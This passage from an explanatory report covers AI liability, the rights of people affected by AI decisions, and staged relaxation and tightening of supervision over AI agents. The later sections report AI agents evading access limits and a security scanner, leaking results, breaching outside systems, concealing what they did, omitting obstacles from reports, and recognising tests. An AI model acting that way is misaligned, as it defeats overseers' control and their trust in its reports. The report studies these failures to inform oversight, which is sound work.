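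Making the user pay for harm also leaves the developer with no reason to invest in reliability. Buyers can't see how reliable a system is, so the developer can't charge more for improving it, and it doesn't pay for the harm either. De Chiara and colleagues prove that user liability can be better overall only when checking is worth its cost and the technology is at an intermediate stage. Once the technology is good enough, developer liability is better because it encourages further improvement. In the example, developer liability becomes better when the system is reliable about 65 per cent of the time before the developer invests.

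If the system starts out 80 per cent reliable, developer liability is better overall but less safe. It produces $2,189 of value per design, compared with $2,044 under user liability, and leads to harm in about 16 designs in 1,000 rather than about 6, because nobody checks. The model assumes that the additional victims are fully compensated, so it counts them as no worse off. That assumption may be reasonable for a damaged wall but not for a death.

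The model also assumes a single developer, a user who correctly anticipates how reliable the system is, courts that always identify the harm, and a liable party that can afford to pay. It assumes that checks expose the same share of hallucinations as the system improves, whereas real supervisors may become less attentive. If buyers could observe reliability, for example through a good audit, making users liable would give both sides the right incentives, and the reason for making the developer pay would disappear.

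A compromise is to make the user liable unless they checked the output, in which case the developer pays. This encourages checking, but in the model users check too much, sometimes only to shift liability. A court would also have to verify that the check took place. If a click on "approve" were enough, the user could escape liability without reading anything. The user and developer could also share liability, but in the model a larger share for the user weakens the developer's incentive to invest.

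### The people affected

The loan applicant didn't choose the AI system and usually can't see how anyone supervises it. Mateescu's *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI* proposes five conditions for legitimately delegating tasks to an agent. The conditions concern the user who delegates the task, but most have a counterpart for the person affected by the agent's work.

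| Condition | Question for the user | Counterpart for a loan applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | Can the user choose what to delegate and change their mind? | Did the bank say that it uses AI, and can the applicant ask for a person? |
| Bounded scope | Are there clear limits on what the system may do? | Does the bank use the application only for this decision? |
| Intelligible oversight | Can the user reconstruct what the system did and why? | Are the reasons specific enough to reveal a mistake? |
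| Contestability | Can the user interrupt, challenge or reverse an action? | Can the applicant reach someone with the power to change the decision? |
| Preservation of practical capacities | Can the user still supervise and judge the work? | Does the bank still have staff who can assess an application without the score? |

**Notice** comes first, because people can't challenge a system they don't know about. Once Article 26 applies, deployers must tell people when a high-risk system in one of the listed uses makes or helps to make a decision about them. Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) says the FCA also wants consumers to understand AI's role, its limits and what they can do if something goes wrong. But The Paypers reports that only 40 per cent of consumers recognise that they have no recourse after acting on financial advice from a general-purpose chatbot.

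The applicant also needs **reasons**. The AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, if the decision significantly affects them and they consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. In February 2025 the Court of Justice interpreted a similar right under the GDPR, after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria led a phone company to refuse a customer a contract. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. An applicant who is told only that her score was too low can't find out that her monthly income was recorded as €400 instead of €4,000.

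An appeal is useful only if the reviewer can reach a different result. The bank could have a second officer assess the application before seeing the score, so that the score doesn't anchor the officer's judgment. Slosser and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for public administration, in which people and software handle cases on parallel tracks, with some of the information hidden.

**Redress** may mean reversing the decision, paying compensation or both. The GDPR lets people claim compensation for damage caused by breaches of its rules. Correcting a loan decision six months later may do little for someone who has already lost the house they wanted to buy, so a deadline for deciding appeals matters as much as the right to appeal.

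Even a good appeals process corrects few errors if most people never use it. Suppose the bank wrongly refuses 1,000 applicants a year, 10 per cent of them appeal, and reviewers correct half of those decisions. Only 50 people get their loans. If clearer notices and explanations raised the share who appeal to 40 per cent, 200 people would get their loans. The bank could help the remaining 800 by treating each successful appeal as a sign of other errors. If one appeal reveals that the system misreads the income of self-employed people, the bank can re-examine every self-employed applicant it refused, including those who never appealed.

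## When can supervision be relaxed, and when must it be tightened?

Checking a system as closely in its second year as in its first week wastes time if the system has proved reliable. But relaxing supervision because nothing seems to have gone wrong is risky, since errors may have gone unnoticed. Under *staged autonomy*, an organisation gives the system more freedom in steps, and sets in advance the test for moving up a step and the trigger for moving back.

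### Three stages

Take the company whose agent pays 500 invoices a day. Suppose a wrong payment costs $1,000, reviewing a payment costs $3 and the clerk catches 70 per cent of errors. The tests and triggers below are invented.

| Stage | What the clerk reviews | Test for moving up | Trigger for moving back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every step | All 500 payments a day, before they go out | 3,000 payments with no error found | More than 36 errors found in a week (the company stops using the agent) |
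| Review of samples | A random 50 payments a day | 3,000 more reviewed payments with no error found | Two errors found in a week |
| Intervention by exception | Payments that software refers, plus a random five a day | None | One error found in the random sample |

Finding 36 errors a week implies an error rate of about 2.1 per cent. Above that rate, using the agent loses money even when its work is checked. At any stage, the agent also goes back to needing approval for every step if it tries to pay an unapproved account, even if the bank blocks the payment.

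Most of the saving comes from moving to samples, which cuts the cost of review from $1,500 to $150 a day. Moving from samples to intervention by exception saves at most another $135 a day, and it makes a rise in errors much harder to notice. Suppose the error rate jumps from 0.1 to 2 per cent, or ten wrong payments a day. A clerk who approves every payment would find about seven errors on the first day. With 50 sampled payments a day, finding two errors would take about three days, and with five a day, finding one would take about 14. By then the agent would have made about 140 wrong payments instead of 30. Leaving referrals aside, intervention by exception is worthwhile only if such a jump happens less than about once in three years. The company might do better to keep sampling 50 payments a day permanently.

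The trigger for tightening supervision also has to allow for chance errors. At an error rate of 0.1 per cent, the clerk would find an error in the larger sample about once every six weeks. If the trigger is two errors in one week, supervision would be tightened needlessly only about once in 17 months.

A system that becomes able to do more damage needs closer supervision, even if its record hasn't changed. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons for strengthening the company's safeguards in August 2026. One was an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and the other was early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of cyber ability in the company's risk framework.

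Intervention by exception works only if something recognises the exceptions. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* describes prompts that leave much of this to the agent, telling it to make reasonable, reversible assumptions and keep working, but to ask the user before doing anything irreversible, or if it gets stuck or the task's scope changes greatly. An agent that misjudges the scope of its task may not ask when it should, so the payment company is safer if separate software also refers cases to a person.

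### What a clean record proves

Suppose the clerk reviews 3,000 payments and finds no errors. By the 3/*n* rule, the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate of errors the clerk would *detect* is 0.1 per cent. Dividing that bound by the clerk's catch rate gives the bound on the actual error rate.

| Catch rate | Bound on actual errors after 3,000 clean reviews | Clean reviews needed for a bound of 0.1% |
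|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.10% | 3,000 |
| 70% | 0.14% | 4,300 |
| 13.6% | 0.74% | 22,000 |

At a catch rate of 13.6 per cent, a spotless record is compatible with about 22 wrong payments among the 3,000. A careful check is worth its $3 when the error rate is above about 0.45 per cent, so the company can stop checking every payment if the upper bound on the error rate is 0.14 per cent, but not if it is 0.74 per cent. The company therefore has to measure the catch rate, for example with planted errors, before it can interpret the record. That measurement is uncertain. If the clerk's true catch rate is 57 per cent instead of 70, the bound rises from 0.14 to about 0.18 per cent.

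The company can also overestimate the agent's reliability if it restarts the count every time the clerk finds an error. Suppose the agent gets 0.2 per cent of payments wrong and the clerk catches 70 per cent of the errors. The chance that the clerk finds no errors in 3,000 payments is only 1.5 per cent. But if the company keeps restarting the count, the agent will reach 3,000 payments in a row with no error found after about 94 working days on average. The company should count every error found since the agent last changed.

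### When the system or its work changes

A clean record, like an audit's findings, counts for less after the agent gets a new model version, new tools or new tasks. If an agent has never been able to issue refunds, its record contains no evidence about whether it would issue them correctly. Similarly, a record of 3,000 correct invoices contains no evidence about credit notes.

The results for OpenAI's models can change a lot with the version and the test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in September 2026, describes a test of whether agents exceed their authority when a task is difficult or impossible. In that test, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48 per cent of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

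The UK's AI Security Institute found the opposite ranking in a different test. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the institute ran simulated cybersecurity tasks and counted unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on. GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent. The institute tested the models without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and they may have recognised the simulation, so these are not failure rates for ordinary use. But a company that had relaxed supervision because of the zero in OpenAI's test would have had good reason to reconsider.

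Six days after the launch, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". OpenAI didn't release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it had too much trouble staying within its authority.

An organisation can recover some of the lost evidence by running a new version on old tasks. OpenAI did something similar before releasing GPT-6 Astra, in a simulation with more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks. GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, though the flags exclude any misbehaviour the monitoring missed. The payment company could run a new version on last month's 10,000 invoices with a fake bank connection. If the results matched the corrected payments, it might start the new version at the sampling stage instead of approving every payment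 again.

### How programmers relax supervision

People also relax supervision without a stated test. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with Claude Code and with agents that other companies built on Anthropic's models. Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (stretches of work between the user's instructions), compared with 5 per cent for users with around 10 sessions.

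Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each action, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. On this reading, experienced users target their supervision better. Data from Anthropic's own staff provide some support. Between August and December 2025, their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The agent also asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, so users didn't have to spot every problem themselves.

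The figures could also mean that users relax supervision out of habit, before they have enough evidence that the agent is reliable. Anthropic didn't measure what share of the agent's errors users caught under either approach. Only 32 per cent of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17 per cent happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gives the rise in interruptions less weight, saying that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

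The most experienced users also had unusually frequent sessions, and may have been keener on automation from the start. The comparison covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day.

Only about 0.8 per cent of agents' actions appeared irreversible, which also seems to favour relaxing supervision. That estimate comes from a Claude model's classification of almost a million actions by other companies' agents, not Claude Code. Long coding jobs with many file edits are over-represented, so the share may well be higher in other work. Even at 0.8 per cent, a company whose agents take a million actions a day would have 8,000 irreversible ones daily. In the same data, people appeared to be involved in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on complex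 ones.

Anthropic argues that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It cites an estimate by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours. In Claude Code, only one turn in 1,000 lasted longer than about 42 minutes. Anthropic warns that these figures aren't directly comparable, since one is human working time and the other is the agent's running time. METR's estimate is also for a 50 per cent success rate, and an agent that fails at half of such tasks needs a lot of supervision.

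Anthropic recommends that policymakers not require a person to approve every action, and instead ask whether people can monitor the agent and intervene. Anthropic sells agents, so it gains if customers spend less time approving actions. Still, its testers' 13.6 per cent catch rate is a good reason not to rely on approvals alone. We don't yet know whether interruptions work better. An experiment could settle this by randomly assigning sessions to approval or interruption, planting the same harmful action in each, and counting how often users stop it in time.

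### Two retreats at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case of tightening followed by partial relaxation. Staff had limited access to a model trained to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one test, it spent an hour finding a way around the limits on outside access, then publicly posted results it was supposed to share only inside the company. In another, it got past a security scanner by taking a series of steps that could each look acceptable.

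OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It trained the model to keep following instructions over long runs and gave users a clearer view of the model's work. It also added a monitor that follows the whole run instead of judging each action separately. The monitor can pause the work until the user has looked at it.

OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access and in July 2026 reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

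OpenAI had a trigger, a remedy and a test before restoring access, but the published results are too vague to show how well the remedy worked. They include no catch rate, and the replayed runs did not always repeat the original misbehaviour. A few weeks without an observed failure is also weak evidence if some failures go unobserved. One of OpenAI's agents entered the Medicare portal a month before the company published its report, and the company found the breach only after publication, when it searched its records.

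OpenAI tightened again in late September, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra instead of releasing it in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that it could carry on without asking permission and use outside tools even when that might be unsafe. But it was also less likely to give up on a task. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to balance pushing through obstacles with staying within permitted limits.

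Another incident had already led to a wider pause. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, on 20 September an agent in training that was supposed to be offline reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and staff stopped the run about two and a half hours later. In that time, the payment company's agent could make more than 150 payments, so a serious violation should automatically suspend the agent until a person restarts it.

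OpenAI halted training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that OpenAI resumed training and internal use on 1 October, after adding safeguards. OpenAI had kept a few outside connections for purposes such as logging. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* says that OpenAI had AI agents attack these connections, and the agents found weaknesses in almost every one. OpenAI now plans to train these models without internet access until it considers its safeguards adequate. Outsiders can't check whether OpenAI has met this condition for relaxing the restriction unless it defines "adequate".

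On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Before widening its use inside the company, OpenAI tested the model's behaviour, better isolated its research environments and built Control Room, a central system that monitors models' tasks and can stop them, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026).

These measures did not solve everything. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but more often left known obstacles out of its reports. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. Thezvi argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects such tests to become more misleading as models improve. Infobae reports that OpenAI is investigating the omissions. Until OpenAI fixes them, a company that switches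 to GPT-6.2 Astra shouldn't rely on the agent's own reports to decide which work needs a person.

### Why it is hard to go back

Supervision is harder to tighten once people have organised their work around a system. OpenAI could shelve GPT-6.1 Astra without taking anything away from customers because they had never used it.

**Competition** makes any delay expensive, because a developer that holds back a model may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic as competing fiercely for business customers. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra days before Anthropic's stock market debut, while raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. This timing doesn't show that OpenAI released the model too soon, and the company had just given up a planned launch. A bank that goes back to approving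 every action its agents take also has higher costs than its competitors. Rules that applied to all competitors would reduce that disadvantage.

**Dependence** on an AI system can make it impossible to tighten supervision after a trigger is met. A company that has kept only one clerk can announce that the clerk will again approve all 500 daily payments, but the clerk has time to check only about 120 and will have to approve the rest unread.

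There is little direct evidence on how dependent organisations have become on AI systems. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users average 20 hours a week with the tool. This is heavy use, but it doesn't show whether they could manage without it.

**Losing the staff** who did the work by hand raises the error rate a company will accept. At the start, the company gained $10 per invoice over the old way of working, and using the system with checks was worthwhile up to an error rate of about 2.1 per cent. Suppose the old staff have since left, and replacing the system would now mean hiring temporary workers and paying late fees, at an extra $30 per invoice. The system is then worth $40 per invoice before the cost of errors and checks, and the company would keep using it up to an error rate of about 11 per cent. Each decision would be sensible, but the company would end up tolerating about five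 times the error rate it would have accepted at first. Any remaining staff may also have lost skill from lack of practice.

The company can prepare for this before it relaxes supervision. One day a month, it could go back to approving every payment, using people from other departments trained for the job. That would cost about $1,350 more than a day of sampling, or $16,200 a year, and would show whether the company can still do it. If a trigger occurs on another day, the clerk can check the 120 most urgent payments and leave the rest until they are nearly due. This gives the company time to find the fault or bring in more people, though the backlog grows by 380 payments a day.

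Someone also has to be willing to tighten supervision when it's needed. A manager whose bonus depends on the agent's savings has a reason to explain away two errors in a week. The company could make the return to tighter supervision automatic and require someone with no stake in the savings to approve any exception.
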